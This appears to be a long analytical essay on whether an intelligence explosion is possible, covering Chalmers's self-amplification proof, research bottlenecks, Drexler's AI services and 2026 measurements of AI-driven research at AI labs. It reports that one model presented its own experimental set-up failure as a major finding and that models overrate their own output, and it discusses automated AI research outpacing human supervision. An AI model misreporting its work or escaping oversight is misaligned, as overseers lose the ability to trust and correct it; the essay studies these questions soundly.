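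How much a maximum matters depends on how close humans are to it. Suppose the highest possible score is 1. If humans scored 0.5, there would be room for only seven of Chalmers's 10% improvements. The hundredfold increase in his example would be possible only if humans scored 0.01 or less. Nobody knows the human score. Hutter doubts that we are near the top but says he cannot rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny advantage near the maximum might decide who survives or holds power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. In that case a small rise in measured intelligence could have enormous consequences, and the numbers would be a poor guide to the danger. (Changing the scale can even make a bounded score run to infinity, though the machines stay the same.)

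Hutter concludes that ever faster computers would certainly bring a speed explosion but might not bring an intelligence explosion. His definition breaks the question into parts people can investigate, such as where humans fall on the scale and how much a small advantage matters, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence can explode.

### Alexander's comparison with physical strength

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the concept of intelligence in 2023 without defining it exactly. He was answering the charge that people who expect an intelligence explosion are Platonists about intelligence, meaning they believe in a real essence behind all the particular skills. He replied that their arguments depend on intelligence existing only in the ordinary, fuzzy way that other concepts do.

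He compared intelligence with physical strength. Gripping, lifting and throwing use different muscles, and somebody could be good at one and poor at another. But people who are strong by one measure tend to be strong by others, so it makes sense to say that one person is stronger than another. Saying so doesn't require believing in an essence of strength or agreeing on how much each muscle counts.

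Alexander argued that intelligence works in the same way. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a critical reply to his post, reports one of his main examples, a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Differences in one score thus account for about half of the variation in the other. This partly answers XiXiDu's complaint that the word "intelligence" adds no predictions, since someone who knows a student's mathematics score can better guess the verbal one.

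Alexander also appealed to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that general learning methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a task. If developers improve an AI by making one general learner larger, rather than by adding skills one at a time, it is natural to say that the AI is becoming more intelligent.

His critic, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, doubts that such correlations carry over to machines, because the correlations depend on people having similar minds. The critic imagines a "football quotient" that combines dribbling, shooting and other skills into one score, which would be a fairly good guide to how well people play football. If the test also had a written part, people who knew the rules would probably tend to play better too. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might have come near the top in the written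 part and could not have taken the physical one, while a trained monkey might have managed the reverse. Nearly all humans have vision, long-term memory and control of their bodies, whereas an AI system may lack any of these. The critic therefore thinks it is pointless to ask whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car.

Strength has the same problem when we compare people with machines. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but it can't throw a ball or open a jar. We call it stronger than a person because we have lifting in mind.

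The critic concedes that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, which are similar systems of different sizes. One commenter on the reply suggests that the amount of computation may play the role in AI that the general factor plays in humans, because larger models with more training data improve at many things together. This strengthens Alexander's case considerably, because the explosion argument mostly compares each machine with the one that designed it, and successive machines may well be similar enough to rank roughly. The ranking becomes less reliable if the machines start to invent radically different designs, as one might expect in an explosion.

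Several of Alexander's readers raised a different objection. One accepted that intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI could have more of it, but said this shows only that intelligence can increase over time, not that there will be an explosion "in the scary sense". Another reader answered that if AI improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence working on it, and AI systems do the work, growth will be exponential for at least some time. That is correct, but critics mostly dispute whether those conditions will hold. A reader who had worked in drug development remembered new drugs becoming harder to find even as the techniques for finding them improved.

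Alexander compares intelligence to strength. Strength is a legitimate concept, and some people and machines are far stronger than others. But nobody expects a strength explosion, because being strong does not by itself make anyone better at producing stronger successors. Intelligence may well be different, since designing machines takes thought, but any such difference has to come from facts about design, not from the concept being legitimate.

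Alexander's argument is enough to defend the claim that AI could become more intelligent than people, at least where the gap is large and covers many abilities, but it doesn't provide a growth rate. The formal definitions could in principle provide one, but each would give a different rate, and a machine could score well on any of them and still be poor at AI research. Neither defence adds support for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is a claim about what more intelligent systems would be able to build, or shows whether a machine that was excellent at building AI would be excellent at anything else.

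## An argument that replaces intelligence with specific capabilities

In the third section of *The Singularity*, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers states the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". He rebuilds it from specific capabilities, choosing ones where people can compare how well different systems perform, and doesn't try to refute critics of the concept of intelligence.

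### Two capabilities in place of intelligence

The new version requires two capabilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to build systems with G. H is a capability that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. Chalmers argues that if people can build a system with more G than they have, then G and H will both explode unless defeaters prevent it.

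In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the language of intelligence "eliminable" and give an example closer to how developers now build AI. In their example, G is the ability to design and train deep-learning systems (the large neural networks behind most current AI), and H is the ability to do scientific research.

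Separating G from H makes the link between growth and its consequences a premise of its own. This makes it harder to slide from one meaning of "intelligence" to another, as the 2018 critique accused Bostrom of doing.

The new version also requires less of AI developers. Chalmers's first version starts with a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. In the new one, people only have to build a machine that is better than they are at G, even if it is poor at other things at first.

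### The definitions and the proof

Chalmers then makes the argument precise. He assumes that each capability has a measure, which gives every system a positive number, with higher numbers for systems that have more of the capability. He needs five definitions:

- G′ (read "G prime") is the highest level of G that a system is able to build into another system. If a team of programmers scores 100 and the best programming system it can build scores 110, the team's G is 100 and its G′ is 110.
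- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, its H is higher by at least the same ratio: H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G beyond which every system exceeds it. H can rise much more slowly than G, but it can't have a ceiling.
- A system is *downstream* from x if x built it, or built the system that built it, and so on, with G rising at every step.
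- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if x can build a system with more G than x has, and if G strictly tracks G′ in x and the systems downstream from it.

There are two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H are far above human levels. The proof takes six steps:

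1. Call humans AI₀. By the first premise, humans can build a system, AI₁, with more G than they have. Let δ be the ratio of its G to theirs, so that δ is greater than 1.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, the best system that AI₁ can build has at least δ times the G of the best system that humans can build.
3. The best system that humans can build has at least as much G as AI₁, since humans can build AI₁. So AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own G.
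4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system. Each can build a successor with at least δ times its own G.
5. Multiplying by δ again and again takes G past any level. If every system does what it is able to do, there will be systems with as much G as you like.
6. By the second premise, enough G brings any level of H, so H passes every level too.

Suppose that people score 100 at G and can build a system that scores 110. Then δ is 1.1. The new system can build one that scores at least 121, which can build one that scores at least 133.1. At that rate, G is about 97 times the human level after 48 generations and about 107 times after 49, so a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, as in the original argument.

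H may take longer. In Chalmers's illustration, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations if δ is 1.1. With a weaker link, where H starts at 1 and rises by one point each time G rises tenfold, the same increase in H would take 2,392 generations. G would still loosely track H, because the definition sets no limit on how much G it may take to raise H. Anyone who expects growth in H to matter soon therefore needs a stronger second premise than the one in the proof.

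The second premise is false if H has a ceiling. Ord describes how a narrow measure could grow to infinity while a broader one did not. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not help much with tasks where no algorithm can rate the quality of an answer.

The proof is valid and depends mostly on its first premise, which implies that the ratio between the G of the best system a system can build and its own G never falls as G rises. If people at 100 can build a system at 110, a system at 200 must be able to build one at 220 or more. If the best it could build were 210, the premise would be false, but progress could still continue. If every system could build one exactly ten points better, G would still pass every level, but a hundredfold increase from 100 would take 990 generations instead of 49. Refuting the first premise would therefore defeat this argument, but a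 critic would still have to show that growth would level off or be too slow to matter.

### Weaker assumptions

Chalmers points out that the argument survives with weaker assumptions, and several of these answer objections that critics had raised against intelligence.

Critics doubt that abilities which go together in people also go together in every possible machine. Chalmers replies that they need to go together in only one type of machine, such as neural networks with a particular design, as long as people can build a machine of that type and such machines can build better ones of the same type. He can therefore concede a lot to critics about other types of machine without weakening his argument much, although evidence about one type would no longer be a guide if the machines switched to another.

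G and H don't have to occur in the same machine, as long as G brings the ability to build systems with H. In Chalmers's example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but a very skilful designer might be able to create happy systems. Similarly, a programming system that could not play chess might write a champion chess program. An explosion in G could then produce an explosion in H among offshoots of the main line of machines that design their successors.

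The amplification need not last forever, either. If a hundredfold increase is enough and δ is 1.1, the first premise has to hold for only 49 generations. Physical limits therefore matter only if they are close to the human level. Bales and colleagues add that the link between a better system and a better successor can be indirect and uncertain. A more capable system might give human engineers an idea for a different system, which might then take them years of trial and error to build. Allowing such indirect links makes the premise easier to believe, but an explosion that depended on years of human engineering would be slow.

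The most important weakening for a bundle of capabilities lets G and H amplify each other. Chalmers says that G doesn't have to be self-amplifying alone, provided that high levels of G and H together lead to significantly higher levels of each. He doesn't develop the idea, but a simple model shows how two capabilities can be self-amplifying together when neither is alone. Suppose each machine's score for programming is 10% above its maker's score for planning experiments, and its score for planning is 10% above its maker's score for programming. Both scores start at 1. After one generation both are 1.1, after two they are 1.21, and after 49 they are above 100. If planning stayed at 1, programming would reach 1.1 and never improve again.

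The same could be true of ten capabilities, or fifty. An explosion could therefore come from a set of skills that have nothing in common except that each helps to improve some of the others. As with the ecologists' predators and prey, the growth doesn't have to be in any single variable, but if one capability stops improving, it can hold back the rest.

### Improvable capabilities and self-amplifying capabilities

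The reply to the vagueness objection is that nobody has to settle what intelligence is, because what matters is whether technological progress can keep improving some key capabilities. The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, similarly calls the dispute over general intelligence a "red herring". Some prominent people in AI have changed their vocabulary for much the same reason. According to *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" and talk about the concrete capabilities that concern them.

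But the informal reply, as worded, is too weak to support an explosion. Technological progress has improved batteries for more than a century and may continue to for a long time, yet nobody expects a battery explosion, because a better battery cannot design batteries. Danaher and Bales et al. both include the missing condition that the improving capabilities must be self-amplifying or must rise along with others that are.

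Imagine that human engineers improve a battery by 10% a year. It will be a hundred times better after 49 years. Now imagine that AI systems do all the work of improving AI. The first 10% improvement takes a year, and each system then works 1.1 times as fast as the one before. The improvements are no larger than the battery's, but 49 of them take just under 11 years. If no improvement can take less than six months, they take about 26 years, which is still much less than the battery's 49.

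A technology that helps to improve itself is not enough for an explosion either. *When Machines Improve Machines* cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observes that we already use our latest technology to build the next generation. For example, engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. The chips got much better, but engineers did a large part of the work, and their abilities did not improve much. An explosion requires the improving capabilities to do so much of the research that gains in them speed up the research as a whole.

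The informal reply does support a more modest claim. If developers can keep improving AI systems at programming, persuasion and scientific research, the systems may end up far better than people at all three, whether people or AI do the improving. Danaher thinks that AI that merely exceeded humans would have many of the same consequences as an explosion, good and bad, though perhaps less severe. Bales and colleagues' account of how AI might gain power likewise requires only systems that are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining it. They suggest "supercapability" as a better name than "superintelligence". The informal reply is therefore enough to support worries about very capable AI, but an argument for the explosion itself also has to show that the capabilities drive their own improvement.

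### Whether "programming ability" is any clearer than "intelligence"

A critic might say that Chalmers has only replaced one vague term with another. Programming includes writing new code, finding mistakes in old code, choosing a suitable algorithm and working out what the user really wants. A programmer can be good at one of these and bad at another, so "programming ability" seems to need weights just as "intelligence" does. The deep-learning example has the same problem, since designing a network and running a large training job take different skills.

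The critic is right that these capabilities are bundles of skills, but they are smaller bundles than intelligence, and people can test the skills in them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, holds that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that help increase intelligence itself. It recommends looking at specific tasks because performance on narrow tasks is "better specified". Two people who can't agree whether a chess champion is more intelligent than a poet could easily agree that one system trained a given network to a given accuracy at half the cost of another.

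If the bundle is still too vague, we can break it into smaller parts, but narrower capabilities, though easier to measure, are less likely to be self-amplifying. An example is Ord's discussion of scaffolds, the software around an AI model that gives it tools and organises its work. A model could redesign its own scaffold in seconds, over and over, and each new scaffold would be easy to test. Ord expects that this might bring some improvements but is very unlikely to take off while the model itself stays the same. A bundle that includes improving the model is more likely to amplify itself, but it is harder to define.

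Chalmers's idea of joint amplification offers a way to avoid this problem, because it lets a bundle of capabilities grow without an overall score. The model with programming and planning gave each capability its own number and didn't combine them. It did need a figure for the effect of better planning on the next machine's programming, but experiments could in principle measure that effect. No experiment could show that a weight in an intelligence score was mistaken, because the weight reflects somebody's view of how much programming ought to count.

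So vagueness remains, but it is less damaging. People may disagree about whether programming includes understanding the user's wishes, but they can assess the explosion argument without settling that, by asking whether machines that understand those wishes better go on to build better machines.

Thorstad (2024), a leading critic of the explosion argument, says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that doubts about general intelligence are "well taken". He grants the concept for the sake of argument, though, and notes that it may be possible to reformulate the explosion argument without it. He mainly criticizes the claim that growth will be fast and sustained. Those objections would apply to G as much as to intelligence, which is a good reason to think that replacing the word does not by itself make an explosion more likely.

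### Comparing systems without weights

Even without an overall score, some systems are plainly better than others. The table gives invented scores for three systems on a few capabilities.

| Capability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Planning experiments | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| Analysing results | 55 | 70 | 80 |

B is better than A at everything, so its weighted average is higher whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. We could still say that B was better than A if we knew only the order of the systems in each row and not their scores.

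B and C are harder to compare, because C is better at programming and analysis but much worse at planning. They tie at 70 with equal weights, so extra weight on programming puts C ahead and extra weight on planning puts B ahead. C is hard to compare with A for the same reason. C leads by a wide margin in two rows, but someone who cared mostly about planning could still prefer A.

If every machine in a series beats its maker on every capability in the bundle, the fiftieth machine beats the first on every capability too. This provides the ranking that the argument requires without weighting the capabilities or assuming a general property of intelligence.

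The longer the list of capabilities, the less likely it is that one system will lead on all of them. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each capability, and the results were independent, one of them would lead on every item in a list of three 25% of the time, and in a list of ten only about 0.2% of the time. These figures are too low for successive systems from the same developer, because real capabilities are not independent and a new system may well beat the old one at nearly everything. The problem is more serious for comparisons between machines and people, which will often have no overall winner if AI stays as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

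However, their own account of general intelligence suggests a way to limit the problem. They treat it as relative to the goals and environments that interest us. For the growth of AI, those are the goals and environments of AI research, so a machine's poor manual skills matter only if it has to assemble the hardware. It is legitimate to leave out abilities that the research doesn't depend on. But people who shorten the list just to get a clear winner may leave out an ability whose weakness would have held the machines back.

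An explosion also doesn't require each machine to beat its maker at everything. A new machine might be slightly worse at analysing results but enough better at programming to design a better successor. Improvement in every capability is good evidence of progress, but progress can continue without it. When a new machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, the useful test is to compare what it and its maker can build.

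Comparisons of this kind only rank systems, whatever capabilities are on the list. B would still be better than A at everything if it led by only one point on each capability, so "better at everything" can't support a claim that capabilities have grown a hundredfold.

### What a bundle of capabilities needs

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Manifestation, the absence of defeaters, has little to do with what intelligence is. Self-amplification and correlation are claims about the capabilities themselves. For a bundle to support an intelligence explosion that matters, they come to four requirements:

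- Coverage: the bundle has to include enough of the work of improving AI that gains in it speed up the whole process. Machines that wrote perfect code would not be enough if progress depended mainly on experiments that they could not run any faster.
- Lasting returns: better machines have to go on producing better successors for as many generations as the explosion takes. Diminishing returns could end it early, even if the machines did all the work.
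- Meaningful growth: statements about how much the capabilities have grown have to describe something real. Bales and colleagues point out that if a capability only puts systems in order, it makes no sense to multiply its level by a number. Nobody could then even state the proportionality thesis for it.
- Carry-over: gains in the bundle have to bring gains in capabilities that people care about, either in the same machines or in others that those machines can build. If they don't, machines could become extraordinarily good at AI research and change little else.

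## Whether a set of capabilities can cover the work of improving AI

Improving AI takes many kinds of work. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model as good as its present one at half the cost. People or machines have to do at least the following:

- Choose the problem, which means deciding that the cost of training matters more at the moment than, say, the model's memory.
- Form ideas for solving it, such as a new network design or a better mix of training data.
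- Write the code that turns an idea into something a computer can run.
- Run experiments, most of them small training runs that test an idea cheaply before the laboratory risks a large one.
- Judge the results, since a gain may be an accident or may disappear in a larger model.
- Supply the chips, electricity and data that the experiments use.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more broadly into engineering and research. With either division, we can find out whether a machine can do a given task without defining intelligence. The list also avoids the arbitrary weights in an intelligence score, because a task matters here according to how much of the project's time it takes, which a laboratory could measure.

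A set of capabilities can leave out several of these tasks and the loop will still run, because people can do the rest, as they do today, though the omissions affect its speed. Chip production may be the easiest task to leave out for a while, because a laboratory can keep improving its software with the chips it has during the years it takes to build new factories. Experiments are harder to avoid, because most new ideas need testing, and a training run takes time however good the programmer is.

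### How a slow step limits the whole

Thorstad borrows an argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. An algorithm consists of parts, such as search, calculation and storage. If engineers cannot speed up the parts that take a tenth of the running time, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If a project takes people 100 days and AI can do 90 days of that work instantly, the other 10 days remain, and the project goes ten times as fast. If AI instead does its part 100 times as fast as people, the 90 days shrink to 0.9, the project takes 10.9 days, and the speed-up is about nine times. If AI can do 99 of the 100 days' work at that same speed, the project takes just under two days, about 50 times as fast.

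In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for several values.

| Share of the work AI covers | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
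| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI can do 90% of the work, it makes little difference whether it does that work 100 times as fast as people or infinitely fast. Raising that share to 99% makes a large difference. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes late, when AI takes over the last few tasks, so a laboratory could automate most of its work before its progress looked dramatic.

The shares have to be shares of time. If an algorithm has ten parts and the one that engineers can't improve takes half the running time, speeding up the other nine can at most double the algorithm's speed.

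Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. This is right if an explosion has to keep accelerating without limit, because, as Ord showed, a step that always takes the same time sets a minimum generation time and so rules out growth to infinity in a finite time. But the bottleneck limits the speed of research, not how capable the machines can become. Even if research could speed up only tenfold, a laboratory would make Ord's decade of progress in a year. It could do so again the next year if enough improvements were left to find, which depends on how quickly returns diminish. The bottleneck argument is therefore much weaker against growth that is finite but too fast for governments to follow.

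The formula also assumes that researchers keep working the same way after AI arrives, although they would have good reason to change. In the 100-day project, suppose the 10 slow days are experiments. After the hundredfold speed-up, they take up 92% of the remaining time, so shortening them becomes very valuable. The AI could spend twice as long planning, which adds only 0.9 days, and pick experiments so well that half as many are needed. The project would then take 6.8 days, almost 15 times as fast as at first, while the formula's limit at 90% coverage is 10 times.

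Reorganisation overcomes the limit only if extra work of one kind can replace work of another. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR includes a case where it can't. In this example, researchers spend half their time coding, and every advance needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time on the other work, but they will make only twice as many advances and produce only twice as much useful code.

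AI research probably falls between these cases. Careful planning can replace some experiments, and a small training run can often stand in for a large one. But the laboratory still has to train the new model at full size.

Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree about how much the slow steps matter at present. Anthropic credited a model with a large gain in staff productivity, but estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that gain, or roughly a fortyfold speed-up in its people's work. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

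The two estimates are closer than they look. In the formula, Anthropic's figure implies that about 51% of the process depends on how fast people work, and Redwood Research's implies about 63%. Infinitely fast staff would then speed up progress by a factor of about 2.1 on the first estimate and 2.7 on the second. Both limits are far below ten, so to reach a tenfold speedup, laboratories would have to reorganise the work or find ways for AI to speed up the experiments too.

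### Drexler's AI services

Good imagined a single machine that designs a better machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an intelligence explosion that doesn't need such a machine. Its model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats AI as a collection of systems that each perform some task for users, such as translating a text. AI development is also made up of tasks, so developers can automate it one service at a time. When the collection includes a service that develops new services, AI technology is improving AI technology, although no system is redesigning itself.

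For example, a laboratory might have five AI services. One proposes changes to a network's design, one writes the code, one schedules the training runs, and one compares the results with earlier ones. The fifth uses what the others have found to train better versions of all five. Each service improves in every round because the others do work that it can't do. The one that writes code, for instance, can't plan experiments. This is a version of Chalmers's idea that capabilities can amplify each other, in which each capability has a definite job.

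Drexler equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop capabilities. If somebody asks for a service that doesn't exist, the collection of AI services can build it. On this view, generality belongs to the whole development process rather than to any one product. The products may include AI agents that pursue goals on their own, but the process doesn't depend on them.

This is the clearest model of a set of capabilities that improves itself. The objections to "intelligence" mostly don't apply to it, because nobody has to rank the service that writes code against the one that schedules training runs. The model also allows for the unevenness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, as long as another service or a person can do what each system does badly.

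The model also doesn't require a moment when AI becomes "general". Drexler writes of "asymptotically recursive" improvement, in which the share of the work that needs people can keep shrinking without reaching zero. Under the bottleneck formula, each tenfold cut in that share raises the maximum speedup tenfold, from 10 times when people do 10% of the work to 100 times at 1% and 1,000 times at 0.1%.

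It is less clear that people can keep control of such a process without slowing it down. Drexler argues that they can, because guidance and monitoring can happen outside the central research loop. This is plausible for monitoring, since an inspector can read the records of one experiment while the next is running. But if a person has to approve each result before the next experiment starts, each approval adds time to the loop. A laboratory could then choose between speed and closer supervision, and competition might push it towards speed.

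Dividing the work among services also creates the work of coordinating them. A person or another service has to decide which service should handle a problem, detect when two services rely on incompatible assumptions, and drop unproductive lines of research. In human organisations, managers do this work and are often the bottleneck.

AI companies have mostly trained general models rather than building AI in the way Drexler describes. The same model may write code, plan an experiment and draft the report on it. One improvement in training can therefore raise many capabilities at once, which makes it easier to cover all the work of improving AI. Drexler's account is more useful as evidence that a set of separate capabilities could improve itself than as a forecast of how that will happen.

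### How much of the work AI does now

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on coding by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Coding is the most visible part of improving AI, but the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it contributes to progress, because coding is only one of the tasks involved and a lot of code is worth little. Redwood Research guessed in another post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

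Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a broader measure and is the source of the 26% figure that GovAI cites. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 types, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result.

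The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, people do everything. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. At AL5, AI does the task with nobody involved. The 26% is the share of the work that Claude led, at AL4. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it at AL5.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from collaborating to leading matters because an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, possibly including which direction the research should take. Anthropic's figure rose very fast, from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but it is based on Claude's rating of its own work. The company plans to let independent evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

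If the rating is right, and Claude did 26% of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. An outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggests a larger effect. Its evaluators spent 11 weeks on it, reviewed data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

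The two results can both be true if AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work. If it made that 90% go 2.25 times as fast and had no effect on the rest, the whole would go twice as fast. METR (2026) had already objected, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

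The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, though. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence anyone has published against Thorstad's argument in the short term, but outsiders can't examine it. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the removed material includes the analysis of various bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI improves AI.)

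Mowshowitz also reports the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were. They may take longer, since companies have good reason to automate the easy tasks first.

### Epoch's test on its own work

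Epoch AI has tried to find out which tasks remain by giving AI models its own work. Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, but its work overlaps a good deal with that of AI researchers. Its staff plan research projects, run experiments, analyse data and explain the results.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round of tests in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's staff judged the output by the standard they apply to each other's work. A score is the percentage of requirements that the output met, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

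A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the job. Some requirements are much easier to meet than others, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Such work can still save time. If a person needs ten hours to do a task but only four to check and repair the AI's version, the task gets done two and a half times as fast. But those four hours are then the slow step, and shortening them would take a better AI, not just a faster one.

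A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

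The result that no model passed any task understates what AI can do. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average also rose by 17 points in about a month.

The specific failures are better evidence about coverage than the averages are. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about what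 the models could do. A human researcher might make the same set-up mistake, but would probably be suspicious when a fifth of the runs produced no answer.

In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. In a loop where AI decides which changes to keep, that bias could lead it to discard improvements. The bias is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 26%, because a model that overrates its output might overrate its share of the work.

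Another Epoch test looked at AI research directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this work.

These tests don't contradict Anthropic's figures. Epoch tested whether AI could do a whole task alone to a professional standard, and found that it could not. Anthropic found that AI contributes a great deal to work that people supervise, but did not report any work that AI could do without them.

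AI now covers the middle of the list best. It writes most of Anthropic's code, and it has become good at running experiments that someone else designed. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

AI covers less of the work of choosing problems, forming ideas and judging results, though it is improving there too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to go wrong at difficult moments, so this doesn't show that Claude chooses better in general. But choosing the next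 step is a large part of what people still contribute, and the gain took only five months.

Outsiders may also find it harder to tell when the remaining gaps close. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Weak judgement will hold back automated AI research less on some problems than on others. A machine needs little judgement to tell whether it has halved the cost of training, because it can compare the cost and the model's performance before and after. A system with today's strengths could therefore make a lot of progress on problems that have a reliable score. It would depend much more on people to decide which problems to work on, and to notice when a better score no longer means a better model.

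## Whether each round of improvement keeps paying for the next

Progress could still slow down if AI systems did all the work of improving AI. Each improvement makes the next system a better researcher, but it may also use up one of the easier ideas and leave harder ones. An explosion requires the systems' research ability to grow, over many generations, at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

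### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that the first effect is strong enough. In *The Singularity*, he supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was not enormously better at design, yet his work led to the computer, while most people design nothing of comparable importance. If small differences in ability have such large effects, a machine that is 10% better than its maker might well build a successor that improves on it by more than 10%.

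Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of a field. When Turing started work, nobody had yet found the easy ideas in computing, and someone equally gifted who entered the field today might add much less. Thorstad also thinks using the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Turing was exceptionally good at design, but the thesis is about how much design ability comes with extra intelligence, which the example doesn't measure.

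The objection about design ability barely weakens the version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a capability G, because G can be the ability to design AI. The objection about timing applies to both versions. The comparison also gives no rate, since nobody can say how many times better a computer is than nothing. It shows that talent can matter a great deal, which is much less than the thesis claims.

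To see how much depends on the thesis, suppose the first AI system is 10% better than its makers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every system builds one better than itself, as Good said it would, but the total gain is 20.6% after five generations and never exceeds about 21%.

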